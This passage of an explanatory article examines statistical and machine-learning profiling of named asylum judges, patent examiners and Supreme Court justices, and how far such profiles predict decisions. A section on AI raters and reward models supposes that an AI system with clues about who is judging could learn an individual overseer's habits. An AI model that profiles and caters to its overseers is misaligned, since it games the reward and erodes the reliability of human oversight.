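# Predictive profiling of individual judges and examiners, and what it implies for human oversight of AI

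## What is profiling of an adjudicator, and why do decision-makers differ enough for it to work?

Profiling an adjudicator means using an identified person's past decisions to model how that person decides. An adjudicator is anyone with authority to decide a case or an application, such as a trial judge, an asylum judge or a patent examiner. The model can be a single percentage (this judge grants 20% of asylum claims) or a machine-learning system that analyzes the text of thousands of rulings. In the United States, companies sell such models as part of legal analytics, the statistical study of court and agency records to inform legal strategy. In France, figures on named judges' asylum and immigration decisions appeared in 2016, and parliament later made profiling named judges a crime.

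In the early 2000s, a Colombian seeking asylum at the federal immigration court in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another, though the same law applied in both cases. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) took these rates from government records in *Refugee Roulette*, and they remark that in many cases the most important moment is when a clerk assigns the claim to a judge. A lawyer who knew only the client's nationality and the judge's name could have made a reasonable guess at the result.

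Asylum judges are often profiled because they decide many claims and most of their decisions are a yes or no. In the United States, these are immigration judges, who work for the Department of Justice and are not part of the independent judiciary. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a nonprofit that analyses government records, publishes a page on every immigration judge with enough decisions to analyse. TRAC reports that one San Francisco judge decided 1,166 asylum claims between October 2020 and June 2026 and granted asylum or other relief in 51.2% of them, while a colleague on the same court decided 136 claims and did so in 22.0%. TRAC's *Examining Current Federal Sentencing Practices* also compares the sentences given by individual federal trial judges, using more than 370,000 criminal cases.

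*Bigger and Better Patent Examiner Statistics* (Tu, 2019) follows up Tu's earlier measures of individual patent examiners, the officials who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. One measure is the number of office actions (formal written responses to the applicant) that an examiner issues for each patent granted. Law firms also compile statistics. Vasquez Law's public page, *US Immigration Court Asylum Decision Statistics*, gives grant rates for all 77 immigration courts and a roster of judges for each. *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, by Sagun, Şirin and Chen, applies machine learning to forecasting how asylum judges will rule. A government can also consult such figures about its own staff. The Trump administration has removed immigration judges who had high grant rates, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum*.

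### How decision-makers vary

Profiling works only if adjudicators differ from one another in ways that aren't purely random. The most widely read account of these differences is *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), which defines noise as unwanted variability in judgements of the same thing, as when two judges in one courthouse give different sentences for the same crime. The book distinguishes noise from bias, which is error that most people in a group make in the same direction. Kahneman, a psychologist, told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. A shared bias matters a great deal to the people it harms, but it can't help tell one judge from another, so profiling relies on noise.

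In their summary of *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein explain the three sources of noise using the example of two judges who each sentence the same ten offenders. One judge may be tougher on average, which is level noise. The two may also rank the offenders differently, because a generally stern judge is easier on certain offences or a generally lenient one is harsher when the victim was vulnerable. This is pattern noise, which in many settings is the largest of the three. Finally, the same judge may treat the same case differently when she is tired or in a hurry, which is occasion noise.

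The table below shows hypothetical sentences, in months. Each judge reads each file twice, months apart, and does not recognise it the second time.

| Case | Judge A, first reading | Judge A, second reading | Judge B, first reading | Judge B, second reading | Average for the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 29 | 25 | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| Assault | 30 | 32 | 31 | 27 | 30 |
| Drug dealing | 28 | 30 | 20 | 22 | 25 |
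| Average for the judge | 29 | 29 | 21 | 21 | 25 |

Judge A's sentences average 29 months and Judge B's average 21, so A is four months above their joint average and B is four months below it. If they differed only in general severity, A would give the fraudster 24 months (the case average of 20, plus four) and B would give 16. They actually average 27 and 13, so A is harsher on fraud than A's general severity would suggest. On assault, A is more lenient than it would suggest. Severity alone would put A at 34 months and B at 26, but they average 31 and 29. The remaining variation is between a judge's separate readings of the same case, as when Judge A gave 29 months and then 25 for the same fraud.

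When a new fraud case arrives, someone with the table can forecast that Judge A will give about 14 months more than Judge B, with eight of those months coming from general severity and six from the two judges' reactions to fraud. They can't forecast whether the case will reach Judge A on a 29-month day or a 25-month day. The average squared distance of the twelve sentences from their case averages is 24. Because variances add, this splits into 16 for level, 6 for stable pattern and 2 for occasion. A perfect profile would capture the 22 from level and stable pattern, but not the 2 from occasion. However, if a judge's swings followed something an outsider could observe, like the day of the week, they would be another stable habit that a profile could include.

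Idiosyncrasy here means a stable difference, which a profile can capture, between one decision-maker and colleagues judging the same kind of case.

### How much of a person's judgement is stable?

Psychologists fitted models to individual judges of all sorts decades before anyone sold such models to lawyers. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, describe the method, called judgment analysis. The researcher gives one person many cases, each described by the same list of features, and regresses that person's judgements on the features. The part the regression explains is the person's policy, and the residual is inconsistency. In Kahneman and his co-authors' terms, the square of pattern noise is then the square of its stable part plus the square of occasion noise.

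In one study that Doherty and colleagues recount, 16 insurance agency managers rated job applicants from files with 66 features each. The researchers fitted a simple model to each manager's ratings and tested it on material they had held back. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 across managers, so the models explained between a fifth and a half of the variation in a manager's ratings. Some of that predictability comes from what all managers agree on rather than from individual differences. But a model built from a couple of hundred of one person's judgements clearly carries over to new cases.

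A model fitted to a person's past decisions can also predict new ones better than the person's own account of how they decide. In one study, 40 university staff assigned salaries to fictitious colleagues and stated how much weight they gave to each factor. For all 40, the weights fitted to their assignments predicted new assignments better than the stated weights did. People can also be wrong about how someone they have dealt with for years makes decisions. After a bitter strike at the Dow Chemical Company in 1971, researchers had union and management negotiators re-enact the bargaining and say how their opposite numbers weighed the issues. The negotiators had dealt with each other for years and felt sure of their answers, but they were wrong. Courthouse lore about what a judge likes also comes from long acquaintance, which is some reason to expect that records of the judge's decisions will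 improve on it.

Disagreement alone is poor evidence of differences that anyone could profile. Doherty and colleagues estimate the correlation between two people's judgements of the same cases by multiplying the similarity of their policies by each person's consistency. If two judges have identical policies, a similarity of 1, but each applies that policy with a consistency of 0.7, their judgements will correlate at only about 0.49. They would seem to see the law differently, but a profile of one would work equally well for the other.

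Doherty and colleagues also object to calling the stable part noise. They argue that a judgement policy reflects a person's goals, values, training and experience, and that two policies may differ because the people honestly disagree. The objection is strong where the law leaves a real choice open. It doesn't affect whether a profile works, because honest disagreement is as predictable as prejudice, but it does affect what anyone should do about the finding.

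### The same file in front of many judges

The clearest way to see how much judges differ is to give them all the same case. Kahneman calls this a noise audit, and it works even if nobody knows the right answer. In an example from the book *Noise*, insurance executives expected their underwriters' figures to vary by about 10%, but the actual variation was about 55%.

In a classic 1981 audit, 208 federal judges set sentences for the same 16 short case descriptions, according to a summary by Kahneman and his co-authors quoted in *The Sound of Uniqueness* (2021), a post on Simple Justice, a lawyer's blog. Sibony and Sunstein report that the average sentence was seven years and that two judges picked at random differed by an average of 3.5 years. The blogger would never have expected judges to agree closely.

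A common criticism of such studies is that busy judges may not take a short hypothetical case seriously. *Noise in judicial decision‐making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) addresses this by examining candidates for judicial office in Poland, whose careers depend on the result of a six-and-a-half-hour exam. They all sentence the same defendant from a court file of over 100 pages. Of the 232 candidates, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine, according to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology. For the theft in the file, some would have stopped the proceedings or imposed a fine equal to the price of six Big Macs, while others would have imposed four months in prison.

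The Polish candidates were at the start of their careers, whereas sitting judges have had years to learn from colleagues what is usual in similar cases. Each candidate also wrote only one judgment, so we can't tell how much of the spread came from stable character and how much from the mood of the day. Finding out would require following the same people through many cases.

### Random assignment and the asylum courts

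Real dockets supply many cases per judge, but no two cases are alike, and a judge with a low grant rate may simply have drawn weak claims. Random assignment, in which a court allocates cases by lot, addresses this problem by giving each judge a random sample from the same pool. Over a few hundred cases, the samples will contain about the same share of strong claims, well-represented applicants and anything else that matters, including factors that no database records. Any difference in grant rates beyond what chance would produce therefore comes from the judges.

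This is the reasoning behind *Refugee Roulette*. Its authors had records of some 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges from January 2000 to August 2004. Administrators in each court spread new cases to even out workloads and without regard to merit, which is close to a lottery. The authors then narrowed the comparison. They kept to fifteen countries whose nationals often win asylum, removed claims by detained applicants as far as the data allowed, compared judges only with others on the same court, and finally looked at one nationality at a time among judges who had decided at least 50 such claims. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues report these results for the four largest courts:

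| Court and nationality | Lowest judge's grant rate | Highest judge's grant rate | Court average | Judges more than 50% above or below the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 88% | 30% | 50% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% | 36% | 45% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 84% | 52% | 28% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 96% | 67% | 14% |

Chance variation in the claims each judge drew cannot explain these differences. The strictest Los Angeles judge in the table decided 117 Chinese claims and the most generous 118. If a judge drew 117 claims at random from a pool in which 36% deserved to succeed, the judge's grant rate would fall between about 27% and 45% in 95% of such draws. The last column understates how much New York's judges differed. The average there is 67%, and no judge can exceed that by half because the rate would be over 100%, so only strict judges can count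 as outliers.

*Refugee Roulette* cautions that a judge far from the average may be the one deciding correctly while colleagues are not, and it opposes disciplining judges based on their grant rates. It also looked for traits associated with leniency. Female judges granted 53.8% of asylum claims and male judges 37.3%, a difference that remained after the study controlled for other factors, including work before appointment. Such correlations allow a profiler to make crude predictions even about a judge with no record yet.

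The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached a similar conclusion with more data and more statistical controls. Its *Asylum Seekers* (2017) analysed 595,795 applications in 28 courts between 1995 and 2014. For the later part of that period, GAO estimated how the chance of asylum would vary for a representative applicant. Moving the case between courts changed that chance by 29 percentage points for people who had applied on their own initiative and by 38 points for those who raised asylum as a defence against removal. Moving it between judges changed the chance by 47 and 57 points, respectively. The extremes in *Refugee Roulette* are therefore part of a wider variation across the system. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* (2016) reports a comparable median gap of over 56 points for the typical applicant.

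The gaps persisted into the 2020s. In TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), which covers six years of decisions up to August 2025, individual judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York City.

The conditions behind all of these profiles have since changed. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that immigration judges granted asylum in 5.5% of the cases they decided in June 2026. Of the 735 immigration judges in post in autumn 2024, the equivalent of 38% have since resigned or lost their jobs. Rodriguez's Associated Press report, *San Francisco immigration court shuts down after purge of judges* (2026), says that San Francisco's court, long one of the most favourable to applicants, has closed.

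New appointments explain only part of the fall, because the judges who stayed also changed. TRAC followed the 130 judges who decided asylum cases in every fiscal year from 2021 to 2026, and three-quarters of them were denying a larger share at the end than at the start, by 33 percentage points on average. So a judge's denial rate is stable only within a given policy climate, and a six-year average may not describe how the judge decides now. When nearly every claim fails, judges' grant rates also can't differ as much, even if their private views do.

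For the same reason, the two San Francisco judges with rates of 51.2% and 22.0% are hard to compare. One decided 1,166 claims and the other 136, and if the shorter record falls mainly in the later, harsher years, part of the gap is due to timing. TRAC has also warned that a higher denial rate in one court than in another does not show bias, since the judge may have heard fewer valid claims. Random assignment supports comparisons between judges who draw from the same pool of cases at the same time, but not between cities or years, or between a judge who hears detained applicants and one who does not.

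Even within one court, assignment is not always random. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues note that administrators sometimes assign cases by hand to correct imbalances, that a returning case usually goes back to its first judge, and that some courts reserve particular types of case, such as those of unaccompanied minors, for one judge. These exceptions were few. A less visible bias can arise after assignment. If applicants who draw a strict judge withdraw or move away more often than others, the claims that the judge finally decides are no longer a random sample, even though the claims originally assigned to the judge were.

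As the invented table shows, two judges may each grant 40% of claims and yet grant them to different people. Because judges with equal grant rates can still differ this way, with a great deal of pattern noise, the disparities in grant rates above, large as they are, understate how much depends on the judge. To find these further differences, a profiler has to break each judge's record down by type of case.

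### Patent examiners

Patent examination offers a second test, outside the courts. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office searches for earlier inventions, usually rejects some of the applicant's claims at first, and then negotiates by letter until the application succeeds or the applicant gives up. In an early study, Cockburn, Kortum and Stern concluded that examiners differ so much that there may be as many patent offices as examiners.

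Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, followed nearly 10,000 patent applications filed in January 2001, 72% of which were granted. Within the same technical unit, examiners with eight or more years of experience had a grant rate 11 percentage points higher than those with less than two years, and the patents they granted were 13 points more likely to have been approved without a single rejection. The more experienced examiners also cited fewer earlier inventions. Technical unit alone explained 18% of the variation in how many earlier patents an examiner cited, while technical unit and the examiner's identity together explained 53%, with both figures adjusted for the number of variables in the model.

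The difference in grant rates between experienced and inexperienced examiners is hard to explain by the applications they receive. Lemley and Sampat interviewed about two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors, and most said that supervisors assign applications by the last digit of the serial number as a rule of thumb, which is close to random. They also checked what the European Patent Office had decided on the same inventions. Experienced and inexperienced American examiners granted patents at the same rate when the European office had granted one, but experienced examiners were more likely to grant a patent when it had refused.

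Grant rates could rise with experience because examiners grow more lenient or because the strict ones leave. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, could separate these explanations because they had data on 1.4 million applications and the career records of some 9,000 examiners, which let them follow each examiner over time. Examiners at the patent office get less time per application when they are promoted. In artificial intelligence, for instance, an examiner on the lowest grade studied gets 45.1 hours and one on the top grade gets 23.4. As the same examiner moved up through the grades, their grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls. Without promotion, grant rates rose over the first few years of service and then fell back. When Frakes and Wasserman did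 not track individual examiners, as a study of a single month cannot, they found the same steady rise with experience as Lemley and Sampat.

Some of what looks like an examiner's character is the effect of workload, and it will change on the day of the examiner's next promotion. A profiler who mistakes workload for character may still predict tomorrow's decisions accurately, but may not predict next year's.

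Random assignment is in more doubt at the patent office than in the asylum courts. *Patent examiner specialization* (Righi and Simcoe, 2019) showed that certain technologies cluster with certain examiners more than chance would allow, even within narrow technical subclasses, and that more specialised examiners grant fewer patents. Bhaven Sampat, who co-wrote the 2012 study, and the economist Heidi Williams conceded to the patent blog Written Description (2017) that assignments usually fail formal tests of randomness. Researchers can still use them if whatever decides the match is unrelated to whether the invention deserves a patent, but they have to justify that assumption each time. An earlier post, *Patent Examiner Specialization* (Righi and Simcoe, 2017), pointed out that the office has to choose between giving every applicant the same chance of drawing any given examiner and sending inventions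 to the people who understand them.

There is strong evidence that individual examiners differ, but any one examiner's grant rate depends on their pay grade and the technology they examine as well as on the person. The evidence from asylum cases is clearer because those cases are assigned more randomly and the differences between decision-makers are several times larger.

### People who rate AI systems

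Developers of AI systems also rely on people who judge one file after another. The model behind a chatbot is first trained to continue text, which leaves it able to give both good and bad answers. To steer it, developers use human raters, who score or compare AI outputs. A rater typically sees a request with two candidate answers and marks the better one. Since no workforce could rate everything a system produces in training, developers use the raters' choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers numerically. It tends to give higher scores to the answers that raters preferred. The reward model then scores the main system's answers, and an algorithm adjusts that system to make high-scoring answers more likely.

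Developers also use ratings in testing, when they ask people which of two versions of a system gives better answers. Other AI models now do part of this grading, so "overseer" here means any person or model whose judgement determines whether an AI system's output is rewarded, accepted or corrected.

Nothing about rating suggests that raters are more alike than judges. One rater is stingy with praise, another likes long answers or dislikes jokes, and both get tired. The form of the rating determines which of these differences show up. If raters give marks out of ten, their general severity shows up just as it does in a grant rate. If they choose between two answers, severity doesn't affect the result, because a stingy rater judges both answers more harshly and still makes the same choice. Raters' consistent likes and dislikes for certain kinds of answer still affect their choices, and in many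 settings these are the largest source of noise.

A reward model usually learns from the pooled choices of many raters. Pooling dilutes each rater's quirks and keeps what the raters have in common, including any shared bias. An AI system could pick up one rater's habits only if its inputs contained some clue to who is judging. An assistant that works for months under one reviewer, or a chatbot that remembers its user, has such clues.

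## How is a profile built, and how well does it predict?

The simplest profile is a percentage, which anyone with a court's records can calculate. Predicting new decisions takes more work. A profiler collects past decisions, identifies who made each one, records the outcomes and case features, adjusts for differences in the cases each judge or examiner receives, estimates the person's tendency, and tests the estimate on later cases. The profile is useful to the extent that it predicts better than someone who knows the case but not who will decide it.

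### From court records to a profile

In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) profiled 13 French appeal judges who decide where children live after their parents separate. French law lists factors for these judges to consider, such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities, but doesn't rank them, which leaves room for judges to differ. Zambrano collected 10,306 cases, which contained 18,937 rulings because a court can rule separately on each child in a family.

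Linking a ruling to one person is difficult when several people contribute to it. French appeal judges usually sit in panels of three, and Zambrano credited each ruling to the presiding judge, so a profile may partly describe the other judges on the panel. Zambrano also replaced the judges' names with pseudonyms, such as Anatole and Babiche, to comply with French law. At the US patent office, a senior examiner signs a junior examiner's work, so the profiler has to choose which examiner's record to add it to.

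The profiler then has to turn each text into data. Zambrano sorted the outcomes into three categories (mother, father or shared residence) and left out 966 rulings that fitted none of them. Zambrano used a language model, Llama 3.3, to read the rulings and fill in a form for each child, then checked the results against 500 rulings coded by hand. The model correctly identified 279 of the 285 appeal rulings in favour of the mother, but only 56 of the 65 that ordered joint custody. Law students who did the same coding made frequent errors in complicated cases. The model also coded 31 features of each case, including what each parent had asked for, any history of abuse or addiction, and whether each parent lived near the child's school.

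A judge who often rules for fathers may simply hear from more fathers who want custody. To account for this, a profiler can fit a regression that includes the features of the case and a separate term for each judge. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) did so in its asylum study, which reported gaps of 47 and 57 percentage points between judges. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) explains that GAO's model estimated how much judges varied around the average after accounting for the recorded characteristics of applicants and judges. The gaps are the widths of 95% intervals for a representative applicant, so they leave out the most extreme judges.

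Another method is to give identical cases to simulated judges. Zambrano borrowed it from Wang Yuzhong and colleagues, who trained a separate model on each Chinese province's criminal cases, gave all the models the same test cases, and measured how far the predicted sentences diverged. They first checked that the measure could detect known differences by copying one set of cases and raising or lowering the sentences by set amounts. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) adapts a similar idea from research on fair algorithms, which tests whether a person's outcome would have changed if they had belonged to a different group.

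### Why short records mislead

Suppose every judge on a court would grant 40% of a certain kind of motion in the long run. After three decisions each, more than a quarter of the judges would have a grant rate of 0% or 100% by luck alone. Ranking judges by their raw rates will therefore tend to put the newest ones at the top and bottom of the list.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each person's rate towards the group average, and pulls harder when the record is short. For example, a judge who has granted 9 of 10 motions has a raw rate of 90%. If the court's average is 40%, the profiler adds imaginary cases decided at that rate. With 20 imaginary cases, eight are grants, and the estimate becomes (9 + 8) / (10 + 20), or about 57%. For a judge who has granted 90 of 100 motions, the same calculation gives (90 + 8) / (100 + 20), or about 82%, because the longer record outweighs the imaginary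 cases.

The weight of 20 should depend on how much the judges' long-run rates differ. In the standard model for such rates, the weight is m(1 − m)/s² − 1, where m is the court's mean and s is the standard deviation of the judges' long-run rates. With a mean of 40%, a weight of 20 fits a court where the standard deviation is about 11 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the weight would be 5 and the estimate for the same judge would be (9 + 2) / (10 + 5), or about 73%. A profiler therefore learns more about a judge from ten decisions in the asylum courts, where judges differ enormously, than from ten on a court where judges mostly agree.

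Even the shrunken estimate is uncertain. In the first example, the judge's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 74%, so she may be no more generous than her colleagues.

A cruder safeguard is to leave out anyone with a short record. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* compared only judges who had decided at least 100 asylum cases between the 2012 and 2017 fiscal years. With 100 decisions, a judge whose long-run grant rate is 40% will show a rate between about 30% and 50% in 95% of samples. A hundred decisions are enough to identify a judge who grants 5% of claims, but they are much less useful once the profiler splits them by nationality or type of claim to find the judge's particular preferences, since each group may then contain only ten decisions.

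Some profilers fill the gap with other information about the person, such as a new judge's biography or any opinions the judge has written in other kinds of cases. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) uses the sources that judges cite early in their careers.

### What a fair test requires

A model's accuracy means little without a baseline. If a court denies 65% of claims, someone who predicts denial every time will be right 65% of the time without knowing anything about the case or the judge. A second baseline, which fewer studies report, is a model that uses the facts of the case but not the judge's identity. Comparing the full model with this one shows how much accuracy the profile adds.

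The test cases should also be later than the training cases, as they would be for a lawyer. The model must avoid leakage, which is the use of information that nobody would have had at the time of the forecast. *DRAssist* (2025) recounts that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo correctly predicted 83% of individual votes on the US Supreme Court, but their method required the votes of the other eight justices in the same case. The method is good for studying alliances on the court, but nobody can use it before the decision.

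Leakage is common in research that predicts a judgment from its own text. Two studies of France's Court of Cassation reported accuracies of 97% and 98.6%. Zambrano points out that the court introduces the appellant's argument with one stock phrase when it will reject the appeal and a slightly different one when it will allow it. A model can therefore identify the result from the wording.

The facts stated in a judgment can also reveal its outcome. A judge who has decided to refuse asylum, for example, is likely to describe the applicant's story as inconsistent. According to *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024), a court usually settles the facts only when it reaches its judgment, so a lawyer making a forecast has the evidence and the arguments but not the findings. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) limits the input to the events that led to the case, the relevant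 law and the arguments, where earlier work had used the whole text. Language models may also have read about a published case and its outcome during training, as *Judge AI* (2026) warns.

### Forecasting the US Supreme Court

In 2002 a group of political scientists and law professors set up a contest between a statistical model and legal experts, and published forecasts for the Supreme Court's coming cases before the justices heard argument. Theodore Ruger and his co-authors described the contest in a 2004 law review article, and *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) gave a companion account.

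The model used all 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided, and only six features of each, such as the type of parties, the area of law and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. For each justice it produced a classification tree, a series of questions leading to a prediction. The first question in Justice O'Connor's tree was whether the lower court's ruling was liberal, and if it was, the tree predicted that she would vote to reverse. It therefore predicted a vote to reverse in two affirmative action cases from the University of Michigan, and was right about undergraduate admissions and wrong about the law school.

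The 83 experts included 38 former Supreme Court clerks. They could read whatever they liked, and each predicted only cases in their own field. On 68 decided cases, the model got 75.0% of outcomes right and the experts got 59.1%. The experts did slightly better on individual votes, getting 67.9% right to the model's 66.7%. Martin and colleagues attribute the difference in outcomes largely to O'Connor, whose vote was often pivotal and whom the experts predicted worse than any other justice. The experts did best on the most ideologically extreme justices, and they also did well on technical questions of procedure. In one such case, all three experts predicted a unanimous decision to affirm, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal.

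This contest is weaker evidence for profiling than it seems, although it became the best-known evidence that statistics can beat lawyers. The Supreme Court chooses its cases and tends to take those it may want to overturn. Over 35 terms up to 2015, it reversed in 63% of cases, so always guessing reversal was a strong strategy. The contest covered only 68 cases, so the model's 75% score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, which is too wide to show that it beat this strategy.

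Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, ran a much larger test on about 28,000 cases and 240,000 votes from 1816 to 2015. They predicted each term with a model trained only on earlier terms. The model used the justice's identity, the justice's past rates of reversal and dissent, the gap between the justice's usual ideological direction and that of the lower court, and many features of the case. Their main baseline predicted whatever outcome had been most common over the previous ten terms.

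| Prediction | Baseline | Katz and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the case | 67.5% | 70.2% |
| Vote of an individual justice | 66.2% | 71.9% |

The baseline had a slight advantage because the researchers chose its ten-term memory with hindsight. Even so, two centuries of data and a detailed record of each justice improved the accuracy of case forecasts by less than three percentage points. The gain on votes was larger, but it combines the effects of information about the case and about the justice. Katz and colleagues also report that the model's advantage dipped under Chief Justice Roberts, when it had trouble beating the rule of always guessing reversal. A crowd of forecasters in an online league called FantasySCOTUS was 80.8% accurate, according to Zambrano's survey of the field, though on a different set of cases.

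### How much the judge adds in asylum cases

The 2017 study of early predictability in the asylum courts, by Dunn and three co-authors, comes closer to isolating the judge's effect on the predictions, because the researchers added information to the model one piece at a time. They had 602,500 records, 35% of which ended in a grant. They trained the model on four-fifths of the records and tested it on the rest, using only information available when the court first notified the applicant of the hearing and the judge. The table compares their results with the rule of always predicting denial.

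| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict denial) | 65% |
| Nationality and language | 70% |
| Nationality, language and date | 72% |
| Judge only | 71% |
| Judge and nationality | 76% |
| Judge, nationality and date | 78% |
| Everything available at the start | 82% |

Using the judge's identity alone improves accuracy by six percentage points over the base rate. Adding it to a model that already uses nationality and date improves accuracy by about the same amount. The paper's abstract gives 80% accuracy for judge and nationality alone, but its results table gives 76%. The 82% accuracy also depends on the lawyer, the court, the type of application and the judge's background.

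Six points may seem few when one judge grants 5% of claims and another 88%. Accuracy reflects such differences poorly because it counts only whether each predicted outcome is correct. If one judge grants 10% of claims and another 45%, the best guess for both is denial, even though the applicant's chance of success is more than four times as high with the second judge. A better measure of a profile is whether its probabilities are right, so that about 45% of the claims given a 45% chance succeed.

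The base rate also affects comparisons between judges. Dunn and colleagues found some judges much more predictable than others, and noted that this partly follows from their grant rates, since a judge who never grants asylum is perfectly predictable. The more predictable judges also held fewer hearings before deciding, which the researchers took as a possible sign of snap judgments. Immigration judges granted 5.5% of cases in June 2026, so predicting denial every time would have been right 94.5% of the time. No profile could have improved much on that accuracy, but an applicant would still have wanted to know which judges were granting asylum.

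Selecting which judges to include can also make a model look better. Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, whose asylum study Zambrano summarises, raised their model's score from 89.8% to 93.8% by keeping only six judges, three who granted nearly every claim and three who granted almost none.

Judges' names can also indicate other facts about a case. In a 2020 study of the European Court of Human Rights by Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling, a model given only the judges' surnames predicted 65% of outcomes correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the panel normally includes the judge elected for the country being sued, so the surnames help to identify that country. Because some countries lose far more often than others, much of the model's advantage over guessing could come from the country's record.

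### One model for each judge

Zambrano's study of French custody cases tested whether a model of one judge predicts better than a model of judges in general. Each of the 13 specialist models was trained on a few hundred rulings by one judge, while a generalist model was trained on thousands of rulings by all the other judges in the data. The models were scored on macro F1, which averages performance over the three outcomes so that the rare ones count as much as the common one. Always predicting residence with the mother would be right about two-thirds of the time but would score only about 27%.

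The abstract compares a specialist score of 92.85% with a generalist score of 82.63%, but the two scores come from different cases. The specialist was tested on 63 rulings by one judge, Orillon, and the generalist on rulings by other judges. In a second run of the same method, the Orillon specialist scored 86.5% and the generalist scored 88.6% on the same 63 rulings.

The study also contains the fair comparison, in which both models predict the same judge's rulings. The averages over the 13 judges are:

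| Method | Generalist model | Judge's own model | Judges whose own model did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 79.2% | 84.6% | 13 of 13 |
| Gradient boosting | 78.8% | 81.7% | 9 of 13 |
| Support vector classifier | 77.5% | 83.3% | 9 of 13 |

Most of the predictive power comes from the facts of the case, and a model built for the individual judge adds roughly three to six points. The gain varies greatly from judge to judge. With the random forest, it was 15 points for the judge called Faubers and almost nothing for Kochias.

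Some of the gain may have nothing to do with the judge. Each test set is a fifth of a judge's rulings, and Zambrano describes no step to keep siblings in the same set. If one child's ruling was in the training data and a sibling's was in the test set, the judge's own model had been trained on nearly the same case, while the generalist had not. A judge's own model may also pick up the habits of the local court. The generalist was also a rather weak baseline. A random forest trained only on the rulings of the judge called Dacrons predicted the other 12 judges' rulings better than the generalist did, by 81.8% to 79.2%, so the generalist had not extracted all the predictive information in the facts of a case, despite training on thousands of rulings from across France. The judge's identity therefore probably contributes less than the measured three to six points.

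Zambrano took the case features from the judgments themselves, which again raises the problem of leakage, especially for features like a parent's fitness that record the court's own opinion. The danger seems small in this study, because removing all the features about parents' behaviour barely changed the scores. Removing the parents' requests, which are known before the hearing, and the child's wishes lowered the scores by up to 30 points.

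### Language models that imitate a particular judge

A model built on coded features can't use what is distinctive about a judge's reasoning, but a language model can be trained on the opinions themselves. *Blind Judgement* (Hamilton, 2023), an early attempt, trained nine models, each on the opinions of one Supreme Court justice, and had them vote on 96 real cases. Together they predicted the court's decisions better than chance, but so would always predicting reversal, because the court usually reverses.

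*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) sets a stricter test. A language model scores each of a judge's past opinions as −1, 0 or +1 on 14 questions of legal philosophy, and the scores combine into a profile. A language model then predicts the judge's position in another case from that profile. The test withholds the judge's name and whether the judge joined the majority or the dissent, so the model can't rely on what it learned in training about a famous justice, though it might still recognise a famous case.

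In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had language models play Supreme Court justices questioning a lawyer, as practice for advocates who can't afford a rehearsal with former judges. They used transcripts from 62 cases argued in 2024 and gave each model the facts, the legal question, the conversation so far and the name of the justice who spoke next. Human reviewers often found the models' questions more realistic than the real ones. The best system won 55.6% of its paired comparisons, against 41.1% for the justices' actual words. One reason is that justices sometimes make procedural remarks, while the models always ask substantive questions.

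The models were less successful at imitating individual justices. Adding a description of the justice's philosophy and politics to the instructions did not noticeably change how combative the questions were. The basic instructions already named the justice, so the description may have added no new information. One model, GPT-4o, did produce more neutral questions when imitating Chief Justice Roberts than when imitating Justice Alito, in line with earlier research on the two men. Questions from five of the eight systems touched on more than 60% of the legal issues raised in the real arguments, but Zhang and colleagues pooled the questions generated for all nine justices, so that figure measures how well a lawyer could prepare for the court as a whole.

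The simulated justices were also too polite. When the researchers had an advocate abandon the client and argue for the other side, the models objected less than 10% of the time. A real justice would almost certainly object. An advocate who rehearses against such a model may learn which topics to expect but still be unprepared for the pressure of real questioning.

*JudgeMeNot* (2026) trains a separate model for each of several Hebrew-language judges, using their written decisions and synthetic exercises derived from them. The method matched the judges' wording, style and meaning more closely than other ways of personalising a model, and its output was indistinguishable from the judges' own reasoning. This is strong evidence that a model can reproduce how a judge writes from a modest amount of text. It does not establish that the model can predict which side the judge will favour, since judges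 who write similarly can reach different decisions.

A language model without a profile is a poor substitute for a judge. When *Judge AI* gave a model an experiment that human judges had already taken part in, the model followed precedent more strictly than the judges did and behaved more like the law students in the same research. A simulated judge may therefore err towards the formally correct answer in the cases where a profiler most needs to know how the real judge departs from it.

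### What the commercial products offer

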